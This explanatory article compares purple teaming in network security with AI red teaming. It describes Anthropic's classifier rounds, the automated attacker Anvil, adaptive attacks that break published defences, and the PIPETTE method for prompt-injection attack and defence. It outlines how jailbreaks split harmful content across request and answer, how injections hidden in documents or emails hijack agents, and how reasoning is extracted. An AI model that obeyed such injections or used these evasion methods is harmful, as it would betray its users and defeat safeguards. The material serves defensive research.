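# Purple teaming applied to AI red teaming and mitigation

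## What purple teaming is in computer security

Purple teaming is a way of testing computer security in which the people attacking a system work with the people defending it. After each successful attack, the defenders add or repair a defence, and the attackers try again to see whether it works. Since 2023, companies and researchers have proposed testing AI models in the same way. How well this is likely to work for AI depends on why it works in computer security.

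Purple teaming takes its name from red teams and blue teams. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A blue team defends those systems by preventing intrusions, detecting the ones that get through and fixing the weaknesses that allowed them. In larger organisations, much of the blue team works in a security operations center, which watches for incidents and responds to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research company MITRE, lists purple teaming among the activities such a center can add once its basic incident handling is mature.

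SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2 (PTEFv2)* (2021), a free guide from a company that sells attack-simulation software, describes a purple team as a collaboration between the red team, the blue team and the analysts who study real attackers, so it need not be a separate team. Some organisations make the arrangement permanent, while others bring the teams together for only a few hours or days.

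The joint work is meant to fix a problem with conventional red teaming, in which the red team works in secret and reports only at the end, when the intrusion may be weeks old. The defenders learn that somebody got in, but they did not see it happen, may not know which of their tools should have raised an alarm, and may never act on the findings. *Test & Evaluation*, a self-assessment scale from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, treats acting on test results as a sign of maturity. An organisation whose tests only generate results is at the second of five levels. It reaches the fourth when it formally tracks the results and uses the findings to change its detection and system design.

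In a joint exercise, the person who can repair an alarm is present when it fails to go off, but this only helps if someone then makes the repair. SCYTHE complains on the web page for version 4 of its *Purple Team Exercise Framework* that most purple team exercises also end in a report that somebody files away. The company has an interest in saying so, since it sells help with the problem, but the admission is still useful because SCYTHE also promotes the method.

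### One exercise, step by step

The two teams need a common vocabulary and usually take it from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. According to Microsoft, MITRE developed it in 2013, at first to support red teaming. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as "credential dumping", which means copying login secrets out of a computer's memory or files. A procedure is the exact steps and commands that a particular attacker used to carry out a technique.

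A team starts an exercise by choosing a realistic adversary. SCYTHE's guide recommends considering who has the intent, opportunity and capability to attack the organisation, and starting with less sophisticated attackers if the team is new to this. *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (Pennington, Applebaum and colleagues, 2021), MITRE's own introduction to the catalogue, gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that searches the catalogue for its industry and finds APT19, a hacking group that has targeted that industry. The group's page lists the techniques it has used.

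Analysts then pick techniques from that list and, where they can, find the attacker's specific procedures for carrying them out. A red team that knows only the technique has to use a generic version of it, which makes the exercise less like the real attack. Before the exercise starts, the teams discuss each technique and write down whether it should raise an alert or at least leave a log entry, so that they can check their expectations against the results.

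The red team then runs one technique in the open. In SCYTHE's version, the attackers share their screen and announce the address they are attacking from, the target machine and the exact time. The defenders follow their normal process and look for evidence. If they find none, or find only a log entry that nobody would have read, the detection engineers (the people who write the rules that trigger alerts) see whether a quick adjustment would help. If so, they make it, the red team repeats the technique, a coordinator records the result, and everyone moves on to the next technique. Repairs that take longer go on a list for later retesting.

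Some detection failures have mundane causes. Pennington and colleagues describe a test of "net view", a Windows command that an intruder can use to look for shared folders on a network. The defenders have a rule that should catch the command, but no alert appears. The rule is correct, but the machine was not sending its logs to the system that checks them, which nobody would have discovered by reading the rule. The defenders then fix the log export.

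Other repairs take several rounds. In another of their examples, the defenders want to catch Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords, and write a rule that looks for the file name mimikatz.exe. They give the rule to the red team, which evades it by renaming the file mimidogz.exe. The defenders then look instead for the kind of access the tool requests to lsass.exe, the Windows process that handles logins. The red team changes the access it requests, and the rule fails again. MITRE's introduction uses "purple teaming" to mean this back and forth, which tests a defence harder than repeating the original attack would, since the first rule would have caught a repeat.

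### Open exercises and secret tests

Working in the open removes surprise. Defenders who know the time and target of an attack will look harder than usual, so the exercise cannot show how watchful they normally are. EU rules for the financial sector deal with this by requiring a secret test first and joint work afterwards.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs "threat-led penetration testing", in which testers attack a firm's live systems using scenarios based on intelligence about likely attackers. It applies to systemically important banks, large payment firms, major trading venues and large insurers, among others, unless the responsible authority finds that a particular firm does not warrant the test. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Within the firm, only a small control team and the management body know about the test. The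 regulation's definition of the blue team requires that its members be unaware of it.

After the attack phase ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. Within ten weeks, the testers and defenders must replay the attack and the defence together. The regulation also requires the control team to run a purple teaming exercise on topics the testers and defenders choose together, based on the weaknesses found and, where relevant, on anything the testers could not try the first time. During the secret attack phase, a firm may have the two sides work together only if the test cannot otherwise continue and the authority agrees.

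The firm must also give the authority a remediation plan that states, for each finding, the root cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the expected completion date. This requirement directly addresses the problem of reports being filed away and ignored, because it legally binds the firm, which goodwill between two teams cannot do.

Advice published by SANS, a security training organisation, instead recommends that a company building its own red team begin with a purple exercise, to find out what its defenders can detect and to get the two sides used to each other, and only then try a stealth attack. This seems sensible for a firm with weak defences, which would learn little from 12 weeks of undetected intrusion. A large bank presumably has basic defences already, and the open question is whether they work when nobody is expecting an attack.

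### What the score means

A small example shows what an exercise measures. The numbers are invented. A company picks ten techniques from ATT&CK and runs one procedure for each. Four raise an alert. Another four leave traces in the logs, but no rule looks for them. The last two leave no trace, because the company does not collect the data that would reveal them. The defenders write four new rules, the red team replays all ten procedures, and the results look like this:

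| Result | First run | After repair and replay |
|---|---|---|
| Alert raised | 4 | 8 |
| Logged, but no alert | 4 | 0 |
| No trace | 2 | 2 |

The detection rate has risen from 40% to 80%, because four attacks that would have gone unnoticed now set off an alarm. The red team replayed all ten procedures, not only the six that the defenders had missed, so the company also knows that its new rules did not break the old ones. It now knows which new sensors it needs to buy to detect the remaining two.

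The 80% measures how many of the ten tested attacks the defenders detected, not the chance of catching an intruder. The company chose the ten techniques rather than drawing them at random from everything an attacker might do. ATT&CK contained 244 techniques at the time of MITRE's introduction, so ten would have been about 4% of the catalogue. Each technique can also be carried out through many procedures, and the company tested only one for each. If the red team disguised the eight detected attacks, as it did with Mimikatz, and only five still raised an alert, the score against a somewhat inventive attacker would be 50%. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what the company wants to know. On the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's scale, the top level for carrying out tests requires several versions of a technique, including evasive ones.

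The score also doesn't account for false alarms. A rule that raised an alert for every event on the network would score ten out of ten but be useless. Pennington and colleagues therefore have defenders write a rule, filter out the harmless events that trigger it, check that it still catches the attack, and repeat.

The count also doesn't measure how good a detection is or what anybody does about it. If the company installed its missing sensors and the last two techniques began to appear in the logs, the defenders would be better off, but the score would stay at eight. Version 4 of SCYTHE's framework replaces pass and fail with a scale from 0, for no visibility, to 5, for an automated and well-tuned response. The earlier version suggests timing how long the defenders take to detect, investigate and remedy an attack.

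### What the method relies on

Purple teaming works in computer security because three assumptions hold reasonably well there.

One is that people can list the techniques in advance. An intruder in a corporate network wants a fairly small number of things, and the operating systems offer a limited number of ways to get them, so past intrusions are a decent guide to future ones. ATT&CK's list covers only publicly reported behaviour, so it leaves out whatever a careful attacker has kept quiet. It can also never be complete at the level of procedures, since even a new file name makes a new variant. But a defender can work through the techniques one at a time and know roughly how many are left.

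The method also assumes that a repair is specific and stays in place. For example, attackers have used Regsvr32, a program that comes with Windows, to fetch and run malicious code from the internet. According to MITRE's introduction, the program has no legitimate reason to go online, so a defender can write a rule that raises an alert whenever someone starts it with a web address in the command. The rule leaves the rest of the system unchanged and stays in place unless someone removes it.

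Even so, such a repair is weaker than a software patch. SCYTHE's guide points out that a technique, unlike a vulnerability, "is not open or closed", and that no patch easily disposes of it. The repair improves the defenders' odds of noticing the technique. Pennington and colleagues warn that changes to a network, or to the data it collects, can weaken defences that passed earlier tests. They caution that on a chart of covered techniques "green doesn't mean done", and recommend occasional spot checks.

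Finally, replaying the attack has to show whether the repair worked, and on a computer network it usually does. The same command does much the same thing each time on a machine with the same configuration, so if an alert was missing before the repair and appears after it, the repair is almost certainly the reason. This is why SCYTHE's guide calls for consistent, repeatable attacks, and why automation is well suited to replaying them. The replay tests the repair only against the attack that the red team replayed, so a disguised version needs its own test.

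Even on an ordinary network, all three assumptions stay true only with maintenance, and it is disputed whether repairs to AI models hold the way network repairs do.

### Terms for AI systems

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its rules, in order to learn where it fails. The blue team in this setting is the people who train the model and build its safeguards. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to divert the agent from its user's task. Developers can respond with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, or with a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Testers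 can check whether a defence works by running a static test, which replays a fixed set of known attacks, as the invented company did with its ten procedures. Or they can use an adaptive attack, which they revise in response to how the defended system behaves, as the red team did when it renamed Mimikatz.

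## The case for joining attack and defence in AI testing

AI companies replace their models every few months and adjust the filters around them in between. The main argument for running AI red teaming as a joint exercise is that a red team's finding is only useful if it reaches the people who can retrain the model or change a filter before the next release. A red team that reported only at the end would often be describing a model the company had already replaced.

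Testing time is also short. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) is a Chinese news report on automated testing at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to the report, the company believes attackers may spend weeks or months looking for holes in a model after its release, while the developer has only hours or days to test it beforehand.

A filter that blocks more attacks will usually block more harmless requests, and retraining a model to fix one weakness can create new ones. After either repair, somebody has to attack the model again and check that it is still useful.

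### Matching the parts

Most parts of a security exercise have a counterpart in AI testing. The counterpart to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, is ATLAS, which MITRE also maintains and organises in the same way. ATLAS covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and attacks on the training process, such as inserting corrupted examples into the training data.

| In a security exercise | In AI testing |
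|---|---|
| ATT&CK | MITRE ATLAS |
| A likely attacker, such as a hacking group | A likely misuser, such as an untrained person seeking help with a weapon |
| A procedure (the exact commands) | An exact prompt, or a whole conversation |
| A detection rule | A safety classifier |
| A change to the system's configuration | Retraining the model, or limiting access to it |
| False alarms | Over-refusal |
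| Replaying the same commands | A static test |
| Disguising the attack after a repair | An adaptive attack |

The closest match is between the detection rule and the safety classifier. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model it protects, much as a defender can add a detection rule without altering the computers on the network. Retraining the model itself, however, may also change its behaviour on requests unrelated to the attack.

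Replaying an attack is also less exact. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers have to repeat the attack and report its success rate. An ATLAS entry such as jailbreaking includes a great many approaches, so testing one covers little of the entry.

### Who has proposed it

Meta brought the word "purple" to AI testing in December 2023 with Purple Llama, a collection of free tools for developers. The first release included CyberSecEval, a set of tests for whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Meta argued that developers need to both attack and defend. The tools covered attack and defence separately, so developers had to combine the two themselves.

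*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft combined attack and defence in what it called a "break-fix" cycle to prepare its small Phi-3 language models. The red team attacked a model, the developers assembled new training examples to address the failures, and the red team then tested the retrained model.

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, recommends such cycles and uses the term purple teaming. It argues that the work of securing an AI system is never complete, and that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, includes the idea as a remediation phase in its October 2026 AI red teaming manual.

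These documents mostly explain why a developer should join attack and defence. Anthropic has provided better evidence that doing so helps, publishing results on successive versions of a single defence since February 2025.

### One defence through its rounds

The defence is a set of safety classifiers for Claude. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company builds them. The company first writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many example requests and answers of each kind, in different languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and the company trains the classifiers on them. When testers find a new kind of attack, the company can change the constitution and generate new examples.

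Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, for a prize of up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

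The company then revised the classifiers and ran an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with the revised ones. No such figure exists for the prototype. The revised classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation.

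In February 2025 Anthropic opened the revised system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, and about 3,700 hours of effort.

The company pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the red team attacked without a blue team responding. In normal operation, the company could have watched for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updated the defence in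 response. Even so, the 4.4% would have been a poor predictor of the results once several hundred people could revise their attacks.

The testing that most resembles a purple team exercise is Anthropic's work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the two bodies' red teams attacked several successive versions of the classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic gave the teams unprotected models so that they could develop attacks before trying them on protected ones. It also gave them design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores in real time. Anthropic and the red teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

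Anthropic patched some of the vulnerabilities the government testers found. For one universal jailbreak, it instead restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A team that receives only a list of successful prompts would struggle to tell which findings need a patch and which need a redesign, and this is perhaps the best reason for attackers and defenders to talk to each other. However, the only evidence is Anthropic's own account, which includes no success rates from before and after the repairs.

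Anthropic worked in a similar way with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. The company and the agency then began developing mitigations together.

Further testing found a more general problem with the classifiers. They judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could split harmful content between the two and make each look innocent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the resulting redesign, in which a new classifier reads the answer together with the request. This cut successful jailbreaks by human testers by more than half but increased the computation required by 50%.

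To reduce computation, the company added a lightweight first check that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. The first check can tolerate more false alarms because they lead to a closer look rather than a refusal. The final version is a probe, a small program that monitors the model's internal activity while the model generates an answer.

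The redesigned system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs. Testers made over 198,000 attempts in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and found one high-risk vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, reports that no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

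These rounds are good evidence for the advocates. Over-refusal and cost both fell while resistance to attack rose, so the developers did not improve safety simply by refusing more. They made the central change, reading both sides of the conversation together, in direct response to what the attackers had found. Some of the jailbreaks also left attackers with a less capable model, whose score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%. The drop varied by jailbreak, however, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find methods that do less damage.

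### Anvil and the human testers

By 2026 human testers were struggling to break Anthropic's classifiers in the time available. In one bounty programme on the biological weapons classifiers, they spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, with weaker ones for another three. That could have meant few weaknesses were left, or that people were too slow to find them.

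Anvil, an automated red team that Anthropic made public in November 2026, suggests they were too slow. According to 智东西, it runs many independent copies of Claude that attack the protected model in parallel. Researchers can give them some opening strategies. Each copy then reads the target's responses, revises its approach and tries again, so Anvil's attacks are adaptive from the start. Anvil can also use the classifiers' scores, which Anthropic's previous automated system could not do. On a set of 124 cybersecurity tasks, with a similar budget, Anvil succeeded at 118 and the older system at 75.

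Anthropic ran Anvil against three generations of classifiers, using the same eight biology questions it had given the bounty hunters. In 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission, and it tied in the other. Anthropic had reported this result in October on the web page where it tracks its safety goals, saying that Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. The company had aimed to outdo its bug bounties by January 2027, and by its own assessment it succeeded.

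Anvil also found three universal jailbreaks, which were more severe than the two best human candidates, both on average and at their worst.

The comparison of strategies is less one-sided. Anthropic took samples of the human and automated attacks and had Claude sort them into types of strategy, of which there turned out to be 54:

| Who used the strategy | Types |
|---|---|
| Both humans and Anvil | 30 |
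| Humans only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

Anvil had a higher average score than the human testers in 21 of the 30 types that both used. The types that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for those that only humans used, but there were three times as many human-only types. A company that replaced its human testers with Anvil would have lost more than a third of the types that people came up with. Some of these might have appeared in a larger sample of Anvil's attacks, and 智东西 does not report whether any of the 18 would have succeeded where Anvil failed.

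In the cybersecurity tests, the protected model had to carry out a whole simulated attack without setting off the classifiers. An outside team of experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic accepted only two, because in the other nine the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each.

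Anthropic's strict rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards. But a real attacker would not follow it, and the nine rejected attempts may be closer to what a criminal would do.

The safeguards did increase the number of messages these attacks needed, from between 100 and 1,000 for most tasks to between 1,000 and 10,000. The largest increase was 28-fold.

Anvil depends on having a capable model that will carry out attacks. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's safeguards, they blocked as many as 97% of sessions, usually at the first request. Being able to turn these safeguards off gives the developer an advantage over outsiders, who would have to get past them or use a different model. The advantage will shrink as capable models without such safeguards become available.

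### Using Anvil to improve a defence

Finding jailbreaks faster improves only red teaming. Anthropic also used Anvil to improve a defence, the classifiers that stop Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning is the text a model produces while working out an answer, and a competitor who obtains it can use it to train another model.

The researchers set tasks in mathematics, science and programming and tried to get protected models to reveal their reasoning. They counted only leaks complete enough to pass a set threshold. Anvil found its first such leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks each found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage here was speed and coverage.

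To make the test quick enough to repeat after each repair, the researchers built a library of 79 sessions, each of which pairs a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions of the defence in the same order. They then measured successive versions in three ways: by replaying fixed attacks, by letting Anvil adapt, and by looking at real traffic. 智东西 gives these results:

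| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the defence missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

In the static test, the defence missed almost 80 times fewer attacks than before, but against an attacker that adapts, the improvement was only about threefold. Someone who saw only the static test would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. The attacks took more effort, but they still worked. Nine thousand requests is a modest number for an organised group with software, though it would be a nuisance for one person to type them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert efforts to copy its models as "industrial-scale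 campaigns", often run through networks of fraudulent accounts.

Microsoft's red team would count tripling the cost of an attack as a kind of success if it makes the attack no longer worth the trouble. That depends on what the attacker stands to gain. The higher cost may deter someone who wants to save a little on training a model, but a group seeking help with a weapon may still pay it.

The live figures matter because they come from real attackers, not from the tool that helped to improve the defence. A developer that uses Anvil both to improve its classifiers and to test them could end up with a defence that works mainly against Anvil. The fall in the live figures suggests that at least some of the improvement carried over to real attacks.

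But Anthropic cautions that it cannot credit the fall entirely to Anvil, because it improved other defences in the same period. New methods it reported in October 2026 may explain part of the fall. Early evidence suggested they had cut the amount of data taken by such copying campaigns by around 90 to 99%. Results also differed greatly between the two models, and on Opus 5 about one extraction attempt in twelve still succeeded.

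### Automating the defenders

Anvil finds weaknesses and measures repairs, and Anthropic's researchers use the results to improve the classifiers. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, a post on the forum LessWrong written in response to Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) tried to automate the repair as well. In a small experiment, they took a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B model that somebody had altered so that it no longer refused harmful requests, and gave an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol, 12 hours to make it safe again without making it useless.

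The agent wrote training examples, retrained the model on them, checked its score on 338 questions, and then started again with better examples. It did this more than 50 times. The final test used a separate set of 337 questions, and another model graded each answer three times. The altered model gave harmful help in 470 of 663 judgments, Google's official release in 26, and the repaired model in 1, so the agent had made the model stricter than the original.

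It also made the model refuse more harmless requests, from none to 25 of 348 judgments (about 7%), compared with 8 for the official release. The experiment's rules excluded any version whose refusals of harmless requests rose by more than five percentage points. The chosen version had passed that check on the practice questions but failed it on the new ones.

A repair loop that runs overnight without a human engineer would ease the shortage of time before a release. In this experiment, however, the final test took its questions from the same two public collections as the practice set, and nobody attacked the repaired model with prompts designed to get around its new training. The single harmful judgment in 663 therefore comes from a static test, as does the 0.4% for Anthropic's classifiers.

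## The case that fixing known attacks leaves models open to new ones

The main technical objection to purple teaming AI models is that training a model on the attacks a red team has found may protect it against those attacks and little else. Critics doubt that this training works like a repair in computer security, which usually stays in place and does one definable thing.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with a familiar software flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by passing commands and user text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. But a language model receives its instructions and the document it is reading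 as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, so a job applicant can hide a line in a CV instructing a screening system to approve it.

The post argues that developers may never fully fix this vulnerability. It warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents makes the attack less likely to work, but the model still has no firm boundary between instructions and data. The post recommends limiting what the system can do, for example by keeping sensitive tools away from an agent that reads strangers' emails. Such a limit holds however the attacker words the injection, so the objection applies more to training and filters than to mitigations in general.

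### Early attempts to close the loop

In *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to keep a defence current by training an attacker and a defender in turn. Both began as copies of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small open model. The attacker tried to draw unsafe replies from the defender in three-turn conversations, and a separate model judged the replies. The researchers trained the attacker on its successful attacks, and trained the defender to recognise unsafe replies and explain what was wrong with them. They did this twice, then updated the defender once more.

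The test used 56 prompts, with three attempts at each. The newest attacker got at least one unsafe reply from the original model on 50 prompts and from the final defender on 34. The share of all replies that were unsafe fell proportionally more, from 35% to 12%. This is a real improvement, but the last update lowered the count only from 37 to 34. The final defender had also already trained on conversations with this attacker, and nobody trained a newer attacker against it.

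*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) reports one round of purple teaming on three models. On a fixed set of prompts, the retrained version of IBM's Granite 3.3 caught 397 of 400 attacks, up from 146. When the researchers ran the same attacking program against it again, the program succeeded between 34% and 76% of the time, depending on the setting, down from 100%. The program's success rates fell more against a Qwen model, to between 8% and 31%. Against Llama, they fell by at most three percentage points, although the program needed two to four times as many queries.

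### Attackers who study the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Most of the attacks used a program that proposed prompts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and revised the best ones. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Earlier reports put attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

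Three of the 12 defences relied on training models on known attacks. One of these, Meta-SecAlign, had a 2% attack success rate on the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel bookings. An adaptive automated search raised that to 96%. On a subset of the defences, the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

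According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed in image recognition. The only kind of adversarial training that gave meaningful protection there used a program to search for new attacks on the current version of the model throughout training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack used. This is a point in favour of repeated rounds of attack and repair over a single round.

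The study also gave the attackers ample computing power, because it tested only whether a defence could be broken. It didn't measure how expensive that would be, which would matter to Microsoft's red team, whose aim is to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. The defenders had no chance to respond to the attacks, whereas a purple team would have retrained the models on the successful ones and had the attackers try again. The results are therefore strong evidence that passing a static test doesn't make a defence trustworthy, but weaker evidence against continuing to repair defences.

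### Whether a better attacker makes a better defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer gets the best-defended model by collecting training data with the automated red team that succeeds most often, which would be the natural choice.

They compared two methods for finding indirect prompt injections. Both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The model writes an injection, receives a reward if it hijacks the target agent, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. Wen and colleagues published the older method, RL-Hammer, in 2025. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives extra weight to rare successes, so that an attacker can learn even when a strong defence blocks almost everything. The developers of both methods meant them for testing defences, so using their output as training data goes beyond their intended purpose.

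He and colleagues ran each attacker on 560 pairs of tasks, one that the user wants done and one that the attacker wants done instead. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.75% of the pairs, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. It also collected more successful injections, 7,132 against 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. Although PISmith had succeeded on about twice as many pairs, the copy trained on its injections was less well defended. The best of the three methods succeeded against that copy on 47.5% of test pairs, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's injections.

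The researchers repeated the test on a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to copy recorded correct actions. The table shows how often the most effective unseen attack succeeded. The last column gives the results for a new attacker that He and colleagues designed in response.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
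|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's data gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first row shows a gap of more than two of the 40 task pairs, each worth 2.5 percentage points. On Llama-8B the two attackers also had similar success rates in training (27% and 25%), so that model provides little evidence about the effect of a higher success rate. The experiment shows that a high success rate doesn't guarantee useful training data, but not that it usually does harm. PIPETTE's own attacker had the highest success rate in training on both models and gave the best defence in every row.

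### A few strategies in many wordings

He and colleagues think that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. It earns as much reward for repeating an old strategy as for finding a new one. Both older methods can encourage variety, but they measure it in the text of the injection. Wen and colleagues had found that RL-Hammer could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, which leaves the attack strategy unchanged.

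To check this, He and colleagues listed the strategies in each attacker's collection and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks from other sources. If an attacker keeps discovering useful strategies, its score should rise as its collection grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first 50 training steps. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.6.

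*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) had similarly found that a model's resistance to new jailbreaks depended on how many attack skills its training data covered, not only on the amount of data. He et al. borrowed its method of listing strategies, but they do not claim to have proved that narrow coverage is the only reason for the gap between the two attackers. The collections also differed in size, and nobody has compared the scores, which a language model assigned, with human judgments.

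### How PIPETTE rewards new strategies

PIPETTE also trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, but part of the reward depends on whether a successful attack uses an unfamiliar strategy. Judging this requires a description of each strategy that doesn't depend on the attack's wording.

A language model first reads each successful injection and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. For example, an injection might contain a false claim that the user's task is finished, or disguise the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list. A second program turns each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

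The system then looks for 32 recurring components, called the dictionary, from which it can rebuild all the explanations. If X is the table of explanations, D the dictionary and Γ the amount of each component in each explanation, the system chooses D and Γ to minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second penalizes using many components at once, so that each explanation is a mixture of only a few.

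When the attacker writes a new injection, the system finds the dictionary entries closest to it, and another language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain it. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rating is the explainability score. The reward for covering new ground is

r_cov = success × (1 − explainability score)

A successful attack that the dictionary fully explains earns a reward of 0, and one with an explainability score of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, however original, which stops the attacker from collecting rewards for gibberish. This reward is added to the ordinary reward for success at half the weight, so familiar attacks still earn a reward, but a smaller one than new attacks.

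Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary to include the newly found strategies. It keeps the old ones because the attacker could otherwise reuse a dropped strategy and earn the novelty reward again.

### How PIPETTE trains the defender

Defending against a prompt injection is harder in one respect than defending against a jailbreak. A model can refuse a user's harmful request, but an agent that reads an email containing an injection has to ignore the injection and still use the rest of the email, because stopping work would fail a user who did nothing wrong.

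PIPETTE first teaches the agent to check, before acting, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. It then trains the agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. This reward alone is crude because an agent that ignores the injection but gives up early scores zero, the same as one that has sent the attacker the user's files, and the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

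PIPETTE therefore also scores each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The developers know exactly where the injection is, because they put it there. They calculate how likely the agent would have been to produce the same token if a note had told it to ignore the injection, and how likely if a note had told it to obey. The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio:

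r_tok = log(probability if told to ignore ÷ probability if told to obey)

Suppose, in an invented example, that the agent begins to call a money-transfer tool, and the token that starts the call has a probability of 0.1 under the first note and 0.8 under the second. The token's score is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes it less likely. Words that the user's task needs get a positive score. Both notes quote the injection in the same format so that the score reflects the instruction and not the layout. After training, the agent works without any notes.

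### What PIPETTE achieved

The next table compares three agents before and after PIPETTE's full training. The attack is the stronger of two adaptive searches. Benign utility is the share of 97 harmless tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Attack success, before | After | Benign utility, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
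| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |

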